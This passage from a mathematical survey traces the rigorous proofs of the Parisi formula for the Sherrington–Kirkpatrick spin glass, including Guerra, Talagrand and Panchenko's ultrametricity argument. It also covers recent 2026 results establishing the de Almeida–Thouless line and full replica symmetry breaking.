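The bound relies on convexity, as the proof that the limit exists does. In the SK model the covariance of two energies is proportional to $R^2$, and $(R-q)^2$ is the height of the curve $R^2$ above its tangent at $q$. For products of $p$ spins the covariance involves $R^p$, and the corresponding term is

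$$R^p-p\,q^{p-1}R+(p-1)\,q^p ,$$

again the height of the curve above its tangent. For even $p$ the function is convex and this height is never negative, so Guerra's bound holds up to an error of order $1/N$. For odd $p$ the function is not convex at negative overlaps, and the sign requires a separate argument.

Proving equality requires showing that, for parameters close to the minimum of $\mathcal P$, all the squares in Guerra's identity become small as $N$ grows. The overlap must then concentrate at $q_0$ under one of the reweighted averages, at $q_1$ under the next, and so on. Guerra suggested this as a starting point, but listed the full Parisi formula only as an "expected" theorem and judged the available technology "far from being able to give a complete rigorous proof". Talagrand announced the matching lower bound that same year.

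## The Parisi formula proved, 2003 to 2017

Talagrand's lower bound matched Guerra's upper bound, which proved the Parisi formula. The proof did not explain why pure states should form a tree. About a decade later, Dmitry Panchenko completed a second proof that first establishes this tree structure and then derives the formula from it.

### The formula as a minimum over measures

Mathematicians now usually write the formula with a probability measure $\mu$ on the interval from 0 to 1 in place of Parisi's function $q(x)$. The two carry the same information, because $q(x)$ has distribution $\mu$ when $x$ is uniform. Let $\alpha(q)=\mu([0,q])$ be the probability that $\mu$ gives to overlaps up to $q$. For the SK model, the version in Chatterjee becomes

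$$\lim_{N\to\infty}F_N=\min_\mu\mathcal P(\mu),\qquad \mathcal P(\mu)=\log2+\Phi(0,h)-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\int_0^1q\,\alpha(q)\,dq .$$

The function $\Phi$ solves the Parisi equation,

$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial q}=-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\Big[\frac{\partial^2\Phi}{\partial x^2}+\alpha(q)\Big(\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad \Phi(1,x)=\log\cosh x ,$$

from $q=1$ down to $q=0$.

The equation describes a single spin in a random field. Its starting value, apart from the $\log2$, is the logarithm of the partition function of one spin in a field $x$. Moving from $q=1$ to $q=0$ adds a Gaussian field of total variance $\beta^2$ in small portions, and $\alpha(q)$ determines how to average over each portion, as the exponent $m$ did in Parisi's one-step formula.

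The integral equals $\frac12\big(1-\int q^2\,d\mu\big)$, so the last term of $\mathcal P$ is $-\frac{\beta^2}{4}\big(1-\int q^2\,d\mu\big)$. This term is the correction for weakened couplings from the cavity calculation, now averaged over $\mu$. If $\mu$ puts all its mass on one point $q$, then $\mathcal P(\mu)=\mathrm{RS}(q)$. The measure that attains the minimum is called the Parisi measure.

### Talagrand's control of the error term

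In *The Parisi formula*, Talagrand (2006) computed the free energy of the SK model at every temperature by showing that the error term in Guerra's identity vanishes for the best parameters.

The argument is easiest to follow with a single overlap value $q$. Let $\psi(t)=\varphi(0)+t\,\frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q)^2$, which is what $\varphi(t)$ would be if the overlap never deviated from $q$. The gap $\delta(t)=\psi(t)-\varphi(t)$ starts at zero, and Guerra's calculation gives

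$$\delta'(t)=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\mathbb E_t(R-q)^2 .$$

Now take two copies of the system with the same couplings and random fields, and keep only the pairs of configurations whose overlap is $u$. Let $D_t(u)$ be the free energy of these pairs, again divided by $N$. Without the restriction it would be $2\varphi(t)$. Talagrand extended Guerra's interpolation to coupled copies, which gives an upper bound of the form

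$$D_t(u)\le2\psi(t)-c\,(u-q)^2=2\varphi(t)+2\delta(t)-c\,(u-q)^2$$

with a positive constant $c$. If $(u-q)^2$ exceeds $2\delta(t)/c$ by a fixed margin, pairs with overlap $u$ have an exponentially small share of the total. So $\mathbb E_t(R-q)^2$ is at most $2\delta(t)/c$ plus an error that vanishes with $N$, and

$$\delta'(t)\le K\delta(t)+\varepsilon_N,\qquad K=\frac{\beta^2}{2c},\qquad \varepsilon_N\to0 .$$

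A quantity that starts at zero and obeys this inequality stays below $\varepsilon_Ne^{K}$ up to $t=1$. The gap therefore closes as $N$ grows.

The full proof needs such an estimate for every level of Parisi's scheme, with two copies that share their random fields only up to that level. The estimates require parameters close to the minimum of $\mathcal P$, because for other parameters the gap is positive and no such bound can hold. The constant $c$ may also shrink near the end of the path, so the proof stops at some $t_0<1$. Because $\varphi$ has a bounded slope, it changes by at most a constant multiple of $1-t_0$ over the remaining interval, and this can be made arbitrarily small by taking $t_0$ close to 1.

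The theorem holds for the SK model with any field, and for mixtures of interactions among $p$ spins with $p$ even. In these mixed $p$-spin models, the energies of two configurations with overlap $R$ have covariance $N\xi(R)$, where $\xi(R)=\sum_p\beta_p^2R^p$ and $\beta_p$ sets the strength of the $p$-spin interaction. The SK model, with $\beta$ absorbed into the energy, is the case $\xi(R)=\beta^2R^2/2$. In the general formula, $\xi''(q)$ replaces $\beta^2$.

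The proof gives the free energy without explaining the structure of the Gibbs measure. Bolthausen (2006), in *On the proof of the Parisi formula by Guerra and Talagrand*, stressed that many things, including ultrametricity, were "still quite mysterious" even with the formula proved. Talagrand had suggested extending the interpolation to three coupled copies, but Panchenko reports that nobody completed this approach despite significant effort.

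### An exact version of adding a spin

The second proof returns to the cavity method. The free energy $F_N$ is the average of the increments $A_j=\mathbb E\log Z_{j+1}-\mathbb E\log Z_j$ for $j=0,\dots,N-1$, with $Z_0=1$. If $A_j\ge c$ for all large $j$, then the limit of $F_N$ is also at least $c$.

Comparing the systems with $N$ and $N+1$ spins gives, up to a vanishing error,

$$A_N=\mathbb E\log\big\langle2\cosh(h+\beta z(\sigma))\big\rangle-\mathbb E\log\big\langle e^{\beta y(\sigma)}\big\rangle .$$

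Here $z(\sigma)$ is the field on the new spin, and $y(\sigma)$ makes up for the slightly weaker couplings in the larger system. Both are Gaussian and independent of the Gibbs measure in the angle brackets. For two configurations with overlap $R$, the covariance of $z$ is $R$ and that of $y$ is $R^2/2$. The formula requires no assumption about the overlaps and depends on the Gibbs measure only through them. When all overlaps equal $q$, the expression reduces to $\mathrm{RS}(q)$.

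In 2003, Michael Aizenman, Robert Sims and Shannon Starr turned this calculation into a variational principle. They replaced the Gibbs measure with an arbitrary random set of weights and a matrix of overlaps between the weighted points, and showed that the free energy is the infimum of the resulting expression over all such structures. Panchenko notes that the cavity computation was much older, and that Aizenman, Sims and Starr also found a simpler proof of Guerra's bound.

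That proof uses Ruelle's probability cascades, the random weights that Parisi's theory predicts for the branches of the tree. A cascade with $k$ levels is built on a tree of depth $k$ in which every node above the leaves has infinitely many children. The children of each node get random positive numbers from a Poisson process with density $m\,x^{-1-m}$, where the exponent $m$ depends on the node's level. The weight of a leaf is the product of the numbers on its path from the root, divided by the sum of these products over all leaves. The overlap of two leaves depends only on the level at which their paths separate. With a single level, the leaf weights are the Poisson–Dirichlet weights of the random energy model.

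For a cascade whose overlaps have distribution $\mu$, the expression for $A_N$ equals $\mathcal P(\mu)$, which is at least the minimum of $\mathcal P$. The lower bound therefore follows if the overlaps of the large system look like those of some cascade, whichever cascade it is.

### A fresh draw or a copy

The tool for showing this is a family of equations that Stefano Ghirlanda and Guerra published in 1998. Draw $n$ configurations independently from the Gibbs measure of one sample, record all their overlaps, and then draw one more. The Ghirlanda–Guerra identities describe how it overlaps with configuration 1:

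$$\mathbb E\langle f\,\psi(R_{1,n+1})\rangle=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\langle f\rangle\,\mathbb E\langle\psi(R_{1,2})\rangle+\frac1n\sum_{\ell=2}^n\mathbb E\langle f\,\psi(R_{1,\ell})\rangle .$$

Here $f$ is any bounded function of the recorded overlaps and $\psi$ is any bounded function of one overlap. In words, with probability $1/n$ the new overlap $R_{1,n+1}$ is an independent draw from the distribution of a single overlap. Otherwise it equals one of the existing overlaps $R_{1,2},\dots,R_{1,n}$, chosen uniformly at random.

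These identities already reproduce a prediction of the replica calculation. In the random energy model at low temperature, two draws coincide with average probability $1-m$. Applying the identities with $n=2$, draws 1, 2 and 3 all coincide with probability

$$\tfrac12(1-m)^2+\tfrac12(1-m)=\tfrac12(1-m)(2-m).$$

With $n=3$, the probability that draws 1 and 2 coincide and draws 3 and 4 also coincide is

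$$\tfrac13(1-m)^2+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12(1-m)(2-m)=\tfrac13(1-m)(3-2m).$$

This is the mean of $Y^2$, where $Y$ is the probability of coincidence in one sample. Subtracting $(1-m)^2$ gives a variance of $m(1-m)/3$, the same value Parisi's matrices gave.

The identities follow from the fact that the energy per spin hardly fluctuates. To obtain them for every power of the overlap, one adds a small random term to the energy,

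$$s_N\sum_{p\ge1}2^{-p}x_p\,g_p(\sigma),\qquad s_N=N^\gamma,\quad \tfrac14<\gamma<\tfrac12 ,$$

where $g_p$ is a Gaussian energy made of products of $p$ spins, with covariance $R^p$, and the $x_p$ are numbers between 1 and 2. By Jensen's inequality this raises $F_N$ by at most $\frac23s_N^2/N$, which tends to zero. For a million spins and $\gamma=0.3$ the change is less than 0.003.

As a function of $x_p$, the logarithm of the partition function is convex and close to its mean. When two convex functions are close, so are their slopes at most points, and the slope here is proportional to the Gibbs average of $g_p$. It follows that for most values of $x_p$ the energy $g_p$ is nearly constant under the Gibbs measure, so multiplying it by a function of overlaps gives almost nothing new:

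$$\mathbb E\langle f\,g_p(\sigma^1)\rangle\approx\mathbb E\langle f\rangle\,\mathbb E\langle g_p\rangle .$$

Gaussian integration by parts turns the two sides into multiples of

$$\mathbb E\Big\langle f\Big(1+\sum_{\ell=2}^nR_{1,\ell}^p-nR_{1,n+1}^p\Big)\Big\rangle\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb E\langle f\rangle\big(1-\mathbb E\langle R_{1,2}^p\rangle\big).$$

Equating them and solving for the term with $R_{1,n+1}$ gives the identity for $\psi(R)=R^p$. The powers together give it for general $\psi$.

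### Why the identities imply a tree

For about a decade, mathematicians regarded the identities and ultrametricity as complementary, because together they determine the distribution of all overlaps from the distribution of one. Louis-Pierre Arguin and Aizenman then found evidence that one might imply the other when they derived ultrametricity from a related stability property, assuming that the overlap takes only finitely many values. Panchenko (2008), in *A connection between the Ghirlanda–Guerra identities and ultrametricity*, derived it from the identities under the same assumption. But physicists expect a continuous range of overlaps in the SK model. Rounding the overlaps to a finite set does not help, because the rounded numbers may no longer be inner products of any set of points.

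Panchenko (2011) removed the assumption in *The Parisi ultrametricity conjecture*. In the limit of large $N$, one can represent the draws as points $\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\dots$ in an infinite-dimensional space, with overlaps as inner products. The identities imply that all the points have the same squared length $q^*$, the largest value the overlap can take.

The main step is a duplication property. Given $n$ points that can occur together, there is another point that has the same overlaps with points $1,\dots,n-1$ as point $n$ has, and is no closer to point $n$ than the nearest of those points. If there were no such duplicate, all candidates for point $n$ would lie in one cluster. The identities imply that multiplying the weight of this cluster by $e^t$, with a known factor to compensate, leaves the distribution of the overlaps unchanged. Letting $t$ grow then shows that the original arrangement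 has probability zero, which contradicts the assumption that its probability is positive.

Now suppose that three points violate ultrametricity, with

$$R_{1,2}=a,\qquad R_{1,3}=b,\qquad R_{2,3}=c,\qquad a<b\le c<q^* .$$

Duplicate each point until there are three groups of $m$ points. Points in different groups still have overlap $a$, $b$ or $c$, and points in the same group have overlap at most $c$. Let $\bar\sigma^1,\bar\sigma^2,\bar\sigma^3$ be the average positions of the groups. Then

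$$\|\bar\sigma^2-\bar\sigma^3\|^2\le\frac{2(q^*-c)}{m},$$

so the averages of groups 2 and 3 approach each other as $m$ grows. Yet their inner products with $\bar\sigma^1$ remain $a$ and $b$, which differ. For overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with $q^*=1$, the contradiction appears at $m=16$: the two inner products differ by 0.2, but the distance between the averages allows a difference of at most 0.194.

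The tree, which Parisi's calculation introduced through the choice of matrix, here follows from identities whose proof assumes nothing about pure states. Together with ultrametricity, these identities determine the joint distribution of all the overlaps from the distribution of one overlap. Cascades satisfy the same identities, so the limiting overlaps must be those of a cascade or a limit of cascades. Inserting these overlaps into the formula for $A_N$ gives the lower bound. The perturbation does not change the limiting free energy, so it does not affect the result.

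The argument also extends the formula to interactions among an odd number of spins. For odd $p$, the sign of the error term in Guerra's bound is uncertain only when overlaps are negative, and the identities rule out negative overlaps. If overlaps below $-\varepsilon$ had positive probability, one could find any number $n$ of points with all mutual overlaps below $-\varepsilon$. The squared length of their sum would be at most $nq^*-n(n-1)\varepsilon$, which is impossible for large $n$ because this bound is negative; for $\varepsilon=0.1$, twelve points are enough. Panchenko used this result and ultrametricity in *The Parisi formula for mixed p-spin models* to prove the formula for general mixtures, including odd $p$.

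### What the Parisi measure looks like

Antonio Auffinger and Wei-Kuo Chen proved in 2015 that $\mathcal P$ is strictly convex in $\mu$. The Parisi measure is therefore unique, which makes the formula easier to interpret. Convexity also means that numerical minimisation cannot settle in a false minimum, and that one can test whether a single atom is optimal by checking derivatives.

They also took the limit of zero temperature. As $\beta$ grows, $\beta\alpha(q)$ approaches a non-decreasing function $\gamma(q)$ that can be larger than 1, and Montanari gives the resulting formula for the lowest energy. For the SK model without a field,

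$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\min_\sigma H_N(\sigma)=-\min_\gamma\Big[\Phi(0,0)-\frac12\int_0^1q\,\gamma(q)\,dq\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ now starts from $\Phi(1,x)=|x|$ and solves the Parisi equation with $\beta^2$ replaced by 1 and $\alpha$ by $\gamma$.

In 2017 Auffinger, Chen and Qiang Zeng proved that the minimising $\gamma$ increases at infinitely many points, so no finite number of steps in Parisi's scheme is exact at zero temperature, although the one-step energy of −0.765 is close. Their theorem also implies that the number of levels grows without bound as the temperature falls to zero. It does not prove that the overlaps fill a continuous range, as physicists expect, because infinitely many points need not fill an interval.

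### Pure states, and results that need a perturbation

Between 2008 and 2010 Talagrand constructed pure states, assuming that the Ghirlanda–Guerra identities hold for all powers of the overlap and that the largest overlap $q^*$ has positive probability $a$ in the limit. As Chatterjee states the theorem, there are then disjoint random sets of configurations $A_1,A_2,\dots$ within which overlaps concentrate near $q^*$. The weights of these sets converge to a Poisson–Dirichlet distribution with parameter $1-a$. This matches the replica prediction that two sampled configurations fall into the same state with average probability $1-m$.

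For the SK model, the identities for all powers have been proved only after a perturbation is added to the Hamiltonian, and this matters more for the Gibbs measure than for the free energy. In Parisi's theory, the free energies of the leading pure states differ by amounts of order one. In the example with a million spins, $s_N$ is about 63, so the perturbation could easily change which states dominate. Panchenko's theorem therefore proves ultrametricity for Hamiltonians whose free energy per spin is arbitrarily close to that of the SK model, but not for the SK Hamiltonian itself.

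Some mixed $p$-spin models, which Panchenko calls generic, need no perturbation. A model is generic if linear combinations of constants and the powers $R^p$ in its covariance can approximate every continuous function on the interval from −1 to 1. For example, a model with non-zero interactions for every $p$ is generic. In a generic model, all the identities hold for the original Hamiltonian, the overlaps are ultrametric in the limit, and the distribution of one overlap converges to the Parisi measure.

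The SK model contains only the power $R^2$, so the same reasoning gives less. The identities hold without a perturbation for $\psi(R)=R^2$, and the mean squared overlap converges to $\int q^2\,d\mu$ under the Parisi measure. This follows from differentiating the free energy with respect to $\beta$, because

$$F_N'(\beta)=\frac\beta2\Big(1-\mathbb E\langle R_{1,2}^2\rangle-\frac{1}{N}\Big)+\frac{\beta}{2N}\,\mathbb E\langle 1\rangle=\frac\beta2\big(1-\mathbb E\langle R_{1,2}^2\rangle\big),$$

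and the derivative of the Parisi formula is the same expression with $\int q^2\,d\mu$ in place of the mean squared overlap. Without a field, one also needs a small perturbation to remove the mirror-image states.

### Couplings that are not Gaussian

The proofs rely on Gaussian integration by parts, but Philippe Carmona and Yueyun Hu proved that other independent couplings with mean 0 and variance 1, such as random signs, give the same limiting free energy under mild conditions on their moments. Panchenko gives an example with 10,000 people, each pair of whom either like or dislike each other at random, and a dean who must divide them into two groups. In a random division, each person shares a group with about 2,500 people they dislike, and the best possible division reduces this only to 2,462.

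The same constant appears in a problem about graphs. Amir Dembo, Andrea Montanari and Subhabrata Sen studied the minimum number of edges that must be cut to divide the vertices of a sparse random graph into two equal parts. If the average degree $d$ is large, this minimum is about $d/4-0.763\sqrt d/2$ edges per vertex. At $d=100$ this is about 21.2, compared with 25 for a random division.

### What the proofs did for the replica method

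Both proofs confirm Parisi's answer, but neither derives it by continuing $\mathbb EZ_N^n$ from whole numbers to zero. Parisi's fractional block sizes appear as exponents in Guerra's interpolation and have a similar role in the Poisson processes of a cascade. Neither proof explains why a maximum over matrices should become a minimum when $n$ falls below 1. Panchenko wrote in 2014 that the original replica method "still remains a big mystery".

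The theorems narrow down where the 1975 calculation goes wrong. Talagrand proved that the symmetric formula for $\frac1N\log\mathbb EZ_N^n$ is correct in the limit for every real $n\ge1$, not only for whole numbers. At $n=0$ the slope of the true limit is Parisi's free energy, because the limits in $n$ and $N$ can be exchanged. At low temperature the symmetric formula has a larger slope at $n=0$, so the true limit must depart from it somewhere between $n=0$ and $n=1$.

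## The boundary of the replica-symmetric phase, 1978 to 2026

The Parisi formula gives the free energy of the SK model at every temperature and field, but it does not show directly where the simpler replica-symmetric (RS) formula is enough. De Almeida and Thouless predicted in 1978 that the RS formula is correct exactly when

$$\Lambda\le1,\qquad \Lambda=\beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\operatorname{sech}^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h),$$

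where $q$ solves the RS equation $q=\mathbb E_z\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)$. In the rigorous theory, as Chatterjee explains, the RS phase is the region where the Parisi measure has a single atom. To prove the prediction, one therefore has to show that the minimising measure has one atom exactly when $\Lambda\le1$.

In *The quantum Almeida-Thouless line in the self-overlap-corrected quantum Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026), Manai and Warzel call this a challenge "despite being in principle a consequence of the Parisi formula". The formula takes a minimum over all probability measures, but de Almeida and Thouless compared the replica-symmetric solution only with solutions close to it, so a very different measure could still give a lower value. Patrick Lopatto ruled this out for the last remaining cases in April 2026.

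### Beyond the line

In 2002, before the Parisi formula had a proof, Toninelli, in *About the Almeida-Thouless transition line*, showed that the RS formula is wrong whenever $\Lambda>1$. Take Parisi's one-step formula with overlaps $q$ and $q'>q$ and block size $m$. At $m=1$ it equals $\mathrm{RS}(q)$, whatever $q'$ is. Let $K(q')$ be its derivative with respect to $m$ at $m=1$. Toninelli found that

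$$K(q)=K'(q)=0,\qquad K''(q)=\frac{\beta^2}{2}(\Lambda-1).$$

If $\Lambda>1$, then $K$ is positive for $q'$ just above $q$, so lowering $m$ slightly below 1 brings the one-step formula below $\mathrm{RS}(q)$. Guerra's bound shows that the true value is no higher than the one-step formula, so $\mathrm{RS}(q)$ is too high.

### A test for the minimising measure

Jagannath and Tobasco (2015), in *Some Properties of the Phase Diagram for Mixed p-Spin Glasses*, reduced the other half of the prediction to a question about a single curve. The Parisi functional $\mathcal P$ is convex, so a measure $\mu$ minimises it if no small change to $\mu$ lowers its value. It is enough to test changes that move a small fraction of the mass to a single point $t$. Up to a constant, the function

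$$G_\mu(t)=\frac{\beta^2}{2}\int_t^1\big(\Gamma(s)-s\big)\,ds,\qquad \Gamma(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x}(s,X_s)\Big)^2\Big],$$

measures the effect of such a change. The measure $\mu$ is the Parisi measure exactly when all its mass lies where $G_\mu$ is smallest. Here $\Phi$ solves the Parisi equation for $\mu$, and $X_s$ is a random field on one spin, which starts at $h$ and accumulates Gaussian noise as $s$ increases. The derivative of $\Phi$ is the average spin in that field.

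For a single atom at $q$, the RS equation gives $\Gamma(q)=q$, and the slope of $\Gamma$ at $q$ is exactly $\Lambda$. The atom is optimal if

$$\Gamma(t)\ge t\ \text{ for } t<q,\qquad \Gamma(t)\le t\ \text{ for } t>q .$$

If $\Lambda<1$, the curve $\Gamma$ crosses the diagonal from above to below at $q$, so both inequalities hold near $q$. The curve could still cross the diagonal again farther away.

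Jagannath and Tobasco proved that $\Lambda\le1$ implies the first inequality for every $t<q$. They proved the second for all parameters with $\Lambda\le1$ outside a bounded set where $\beta$ is above 3/2, away from the critical point at $\beta=1$ and $h=0$. One of their simpler arguments covers every point with $\beta^2(1-q)\le1$, which at low temperature means $\Lambda$ up to about 2/3.

### A random field and a second-moment argument

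Chen (2021), in *On the Almeida-Thouless transition line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved that the AT line is exact if the field on each spin is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance $h^2$. For $t>q$, Chen showed that

$$\Gamma'(t)\le\beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\operatorname{sech}^4\big(z\sqrt{h^2+\beta^2t}\big).$$

At $t=q$ the right-hand side is this model's version of $\Lambda$. The right-hand side decreases with $t$, because a wider Gaussian centred at zero has less probability near zero, where $\operatorname{sech}^4$ is large. The slope therefore stays at or below 1, and $\Gamma$ stays below the diagonal. *On the de Almeida–Thouless Transition Surface in the Multi-Species SK Model* (Kim, 2025) extended the result to systems with several kinds of spin.

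With a fixed field the Gaussian is centred at $h$, and increasing its variance can make values near zero more likely. Chen gives an example with $\beta=4.05$ and $h=5$, where $q\approx0.909$. The corresponding bound rises from about 0.98 at $t=q$ to about 1.01 at $t=1$, so it no longer guarantees that the slope is below 1.

In *The Replica Symmetric Formula for the SK Model Revisited* (2021), Brennecke and Yau tried to prove the replica-symmetric formula up to the line without the Parisi formula, by comparing the first two moments of $Z_N$. With a field, the plain version of this argument fails at every $\beta>0$ because the annealed value, $\mathrm{RS}(0)$, is larger than $\mathrm{RS}(q)$, so the average of $Z_N$ is exponentially larger than its typical value.

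Brennecke and Yau therefore first conditioned on approximate values of the average spins, which Erwin Bolthausen had constructed iteratively. They measured each spin relative to its approximate average, which leaves a problem similar to the one without a field. The conditional first moment then gives the right answer throughout the region $\Lambda\le1$. To control the second moment, they needed the stronger condition $\beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\operatorname{sech}^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)\le1$. Since $1-q=\mathbb E_z\operatorname{sech}^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)$, this is the condition $\beta^2(1-q)\le1$ that Jagannath and Tobasco had already covered. The new proof covers no new parameters, but it does not use the Parisi formula.

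### Lopatto's proof

In *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida–Thouless line in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model*, Lopatto (2026) proved both inequalities for $\Gamma$ whenever $h>0$ and $\Lambda\le1$. Lopatto used large language models to suggest arguments, help draft and revise the text, and code simulations to check the results.

**Below $q$.** For $t\le q$ the field is $X_t=h+\beta W_t$, where $W$ is a Brownian motion, so it gains Gaussian noise with variance $\beta^2$ per unit of $t$. The average spin at $t$ is the expected value of $\tanh X_q$ given $X_t$. Hence $q-\Gamma(t)$ is the average variance that $\tanh X_q$ still has once $X_t$ is known. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a function of a Gaussian variable by the variable's variance times the mean squared slope of the function. The noise still to come has variance $\beta^2(q-t)$, and the slope of $\tanh$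 is $\operatorname{sech}^2$, so

$$q-\Gamma(t)\le\beta^2(q-t)\,\mathbb E\operatorname{sech}^4(X_q)=\Lambda(q-t).$$

Rearranging gives $\Gamma(t)-t\ge(1-\Lambda)(q-t)\ge0$.

**Above $q$.** For $t>q$ the average spin is simply $m_t=\tanh(X_t)$, and the field has an additional drift $\beta^2\tanh(X_t)$. Itô's formula, the chain rule for such random processes, shows that the drift cancels in the equation for $m_t$:

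$$dm_t=\beta(1-m_t^2)\,dW_t,\qquad \Gamma'(t)=\beta^2\,\mathbb E\big[(1-m_t^2)^2\big].$$

Since $\Gamma(q)=q$, it is enough to show that this slope never exceeds 1.

Suppose first that $\beta^2(1-q)\le1$. The number $1-m_t^2$ lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it cannot increase it. Also, $\Gamma$ never decreases. Therefore

$$\Gamma'(t)\le\beta^2\big(1-\Gamma(t)\big)\le\beta^2(1-q)\le1 .$$

If $\beta^2(1-q)>1$, this bound is too weak. Lopatto first shows that in this case $h<\beta^2q$, because the opposite assumption leads to $\beta^2(1-q)\le1$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. He then computes the distribution of $X_t$ exactly. With $\lambda=\beta^2(t-q)$ and $p$ the density of $X_q$,

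$$\mathbb E\operatorname{sech}^4(X_t)=e^{-\lambda/2}\int w(x)\,\mathbb E_z\operatorname{sech}^3(x+\sqrt\lambda\,z)\,dx,\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)+p(-x)}{2\cosh x}.$$

The function $\operatorname{sech}^3$ is symmetric and decreases away from zero, and because $h<\beta^2q$, so does $w$. Adding Gaussian noise spreads out the peak of $\operatorname{sech}^3$, which can only reduce its integral against $w$. Without the noise, the integral equals $\mathbb E\operatorname{sech}^4(X_q)=\Lambda/\beta^2$. It follows that

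$$\Gamma'(t)\le\Lambda\,e^{-\beta^2(t-q)/2}\le1 .$$

In Chen's example, $\beta^2(1-q)$ is about 1.49, so the second case applies. Lopatto's bound on the slope falls from 0.98 at $t=q$ to 0.47 at $t=1$. Chen's estimate rises because it omits the exponential factor.

Together with Toninelli's result, this proves that the AT line is the exact boundary for every positive field. Lopatto also shows that the line is a smooth curve along which $h$ increases steadily from 0 as $\beta$ increases from 1.

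### A rate of convergence

In August 2026, Kusuoka and Nakajima (2026), in *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, gave another proof, which does not use the Parisi formula and does provide a rate. In any closed and bounded part of the region where $h>0$ and $\Lambda<1$, there is a constant $C$ such that for every $N$

$$\mathbb E\big\langle(R_{1,2}-q)^2\big\rangle\le\frac CN,\qquad 0\le\mathrm{RS}(q)-F_N\le\frac CN .$$

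They formalised their main results in Lean.

The two also proved that $\sqrt N(R_{1,2}-q)$ converges to a Gaussian variable, whose variance diverges at the AT line. In 2006, Guerra had announced a proof up to the line in *The replica symmetric region in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick mean field spin glass model*. His proof relied on such Gaussian fluctuations, but Kusuoka and Nakajima report that earlier work had established them in the presence of a field only for sufficiently small $\beta$. In 2021, Chen, and separately Brennecke and Yau, still described the problem as open.

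A further result recovers the replica calculation of 1978. Write $Q_{ab}=R_{a,b}-q$ for the overlap deviations among four independent draws. Then

$$N\,\mathbb E\big\langle Q_{12}^2-2Q_{12}Q_{13}+Q_{12}Q_{34}\big\rangle\longrightarrow\frac{\Lambda}{\beta^2(1-\Lambda)} .$$

The factor $1-\Lambda$ is the curvature that de Almeida and Thouless found by letting the number of copies go to zero. In the theorem, it controls the fluctuations of ordinary samples, which grow roughly tenfold as $\Lambda$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

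### Below the critical temperature without a field

*Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026), also written with the help of language models, determines what replaces the single atom when there is no field. For every $\beta>1$, the Parisi measure is supported on a whole interval from 0 to some $q_\beta$, with a smooth density and an atom at $q_\beta$. Physicists had expected this continuous range, but earlier theorems had established it only just below the critical temperature.

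The proof again uses the curve $\Gamma$. At every point of the support, $\Gamma(t)=t$ and the slope is at most 1. If the support had a gap, the average slope across it would be 1. For a gap with some mass below it, Lopatto shows that the slope first decreases and then increases, although one of these parts may be missing. The slope is therefore largest at an end of the gap, where it is at most 1, so the average would be less than 1. A simpler argument excludes a gap that starts at 0 with no mass there.

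The atom at $q_\beta$ has weight greater than $\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$. Physicists' calculations predict about 0.452 in the limit of zero temperature.

### Models in which the same test fails

Jagannath and Tobasco conjectured that the AT condition, with $\xi''(q)$ in place of $\beta^2$, gives the right boundary for all mixed $p$-spin models, though they doubted that it holds in full generality. They proved that the RS formula is wrong whenever the condition fails. In February 2026, Mourrat and Schertzer's *On the local nature of the de Almeida-Thouless line* showed that the formula can be wrong even when the condition holds.

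Their counterexample adds a strong $p$-spin interaction, with $p\ge3$, to the SK model without a field. In the earlier notation, $\xi(R)=\beta^2\xi_0(R)$ with

$$\xi_0(R)=\frac{R^2}{2}+\frac{(CR)^p}{p}.$$

The replica-symmetric solution has $q=0$, and the test depends only on the curvature of $\xi_0$ at zero. The second term adds nothing to that curvature, so the condition is $\beta^2\le1$ however large $C$ is.

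For $p=3$, $C=2$ and $\beta=0.9$, the test value is 0.81, which indicates a stable solution. The RS free energy is the annealed value, $\log2+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\xi_0(1)$, which implies an entropy of $\log2-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\xi_0(1)\approx-0.59$ per spin. This negative value rules out the RS solution. Mourrat and Schertzer instead prove that the RS solution fails when $C$ is large, using an upper bound on the free energy that is below the annealed value.

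In such a model, $G$ has a local minimum at $q$ but takes a lower value at some overlap further away. The solution is locally stable, because moving mass to nearby overlaps does not improve it, but it is not globally optimal. Choosing $q$ more carefully does not fix the test. Mourrat and Schertzer give examples in which $q=0$ is the only minimiser of the RS formula and satisfies the test with strict inequality, yet the Parisi measure has more than one atom.

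For a pure $p$-spin model with $p\ge3$ and no field, the test value is zero at every temperature, so the test never detects the symmetry breaking at low temperature. Kim notes that the AT line is also inexact for the Ghatak–Sherrington model, another variant of SK.

Mourrat and Schertzer still described the SK case as open two months before Lopatto proved that local stability implies global optimality in that model. The proof uses formulas specific to the SK model, so a replica calculation for another model that checks only local stability does not establish that its symmetric solution is correct. The check excludes solutions with overlaps close to $q$, but a solution with an additional overlap far from $q$ may still be better.

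For mixed $p$-spin models, one can determine whether the replica-symmetric solution is correct by checking whether $G(t)\ge G(q)$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Where no Parisi formula has been proved, one can compare the symmetric solution with a one-step solution whose overlaps are far apart. This is a stronger check than local stability, but it still relies on the replica method.

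## Spin glasses that the proofs cover only in part, 2001 to 2026

The proofs of the Parisi formula use special features of the SK model. The covariance of two energies is a convex function of a single overlap, and the field on each spin is a sum of many weak couplings, which makes it nearly Gaussian. The covariance may not be convex in a model with several groups of spins. On a sparse random graph, each spin has only a few neighbours, so the field on it is not Gaussian. On a lattice, the overlap does not determine the covariance of two energies.

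### Two groups of spins

In a multi-species model, the spins belong to several groups, and the variance of a coupling depends on the groups it connects. The bipartite model has two groups, $A$ and $B$, and only couples spins in different groups. With $N/2$ spins in each,

$$H_N(\sigma)=-\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i\in A,\,j\in B}g_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j,\qquad \mathbb E\big[H_N(\sigma^1)H_N(\sigma^2)\big]=\frac N4\,xy ,$$

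where $x$ and $y$ are the overlaps within $A$ and within $B$.

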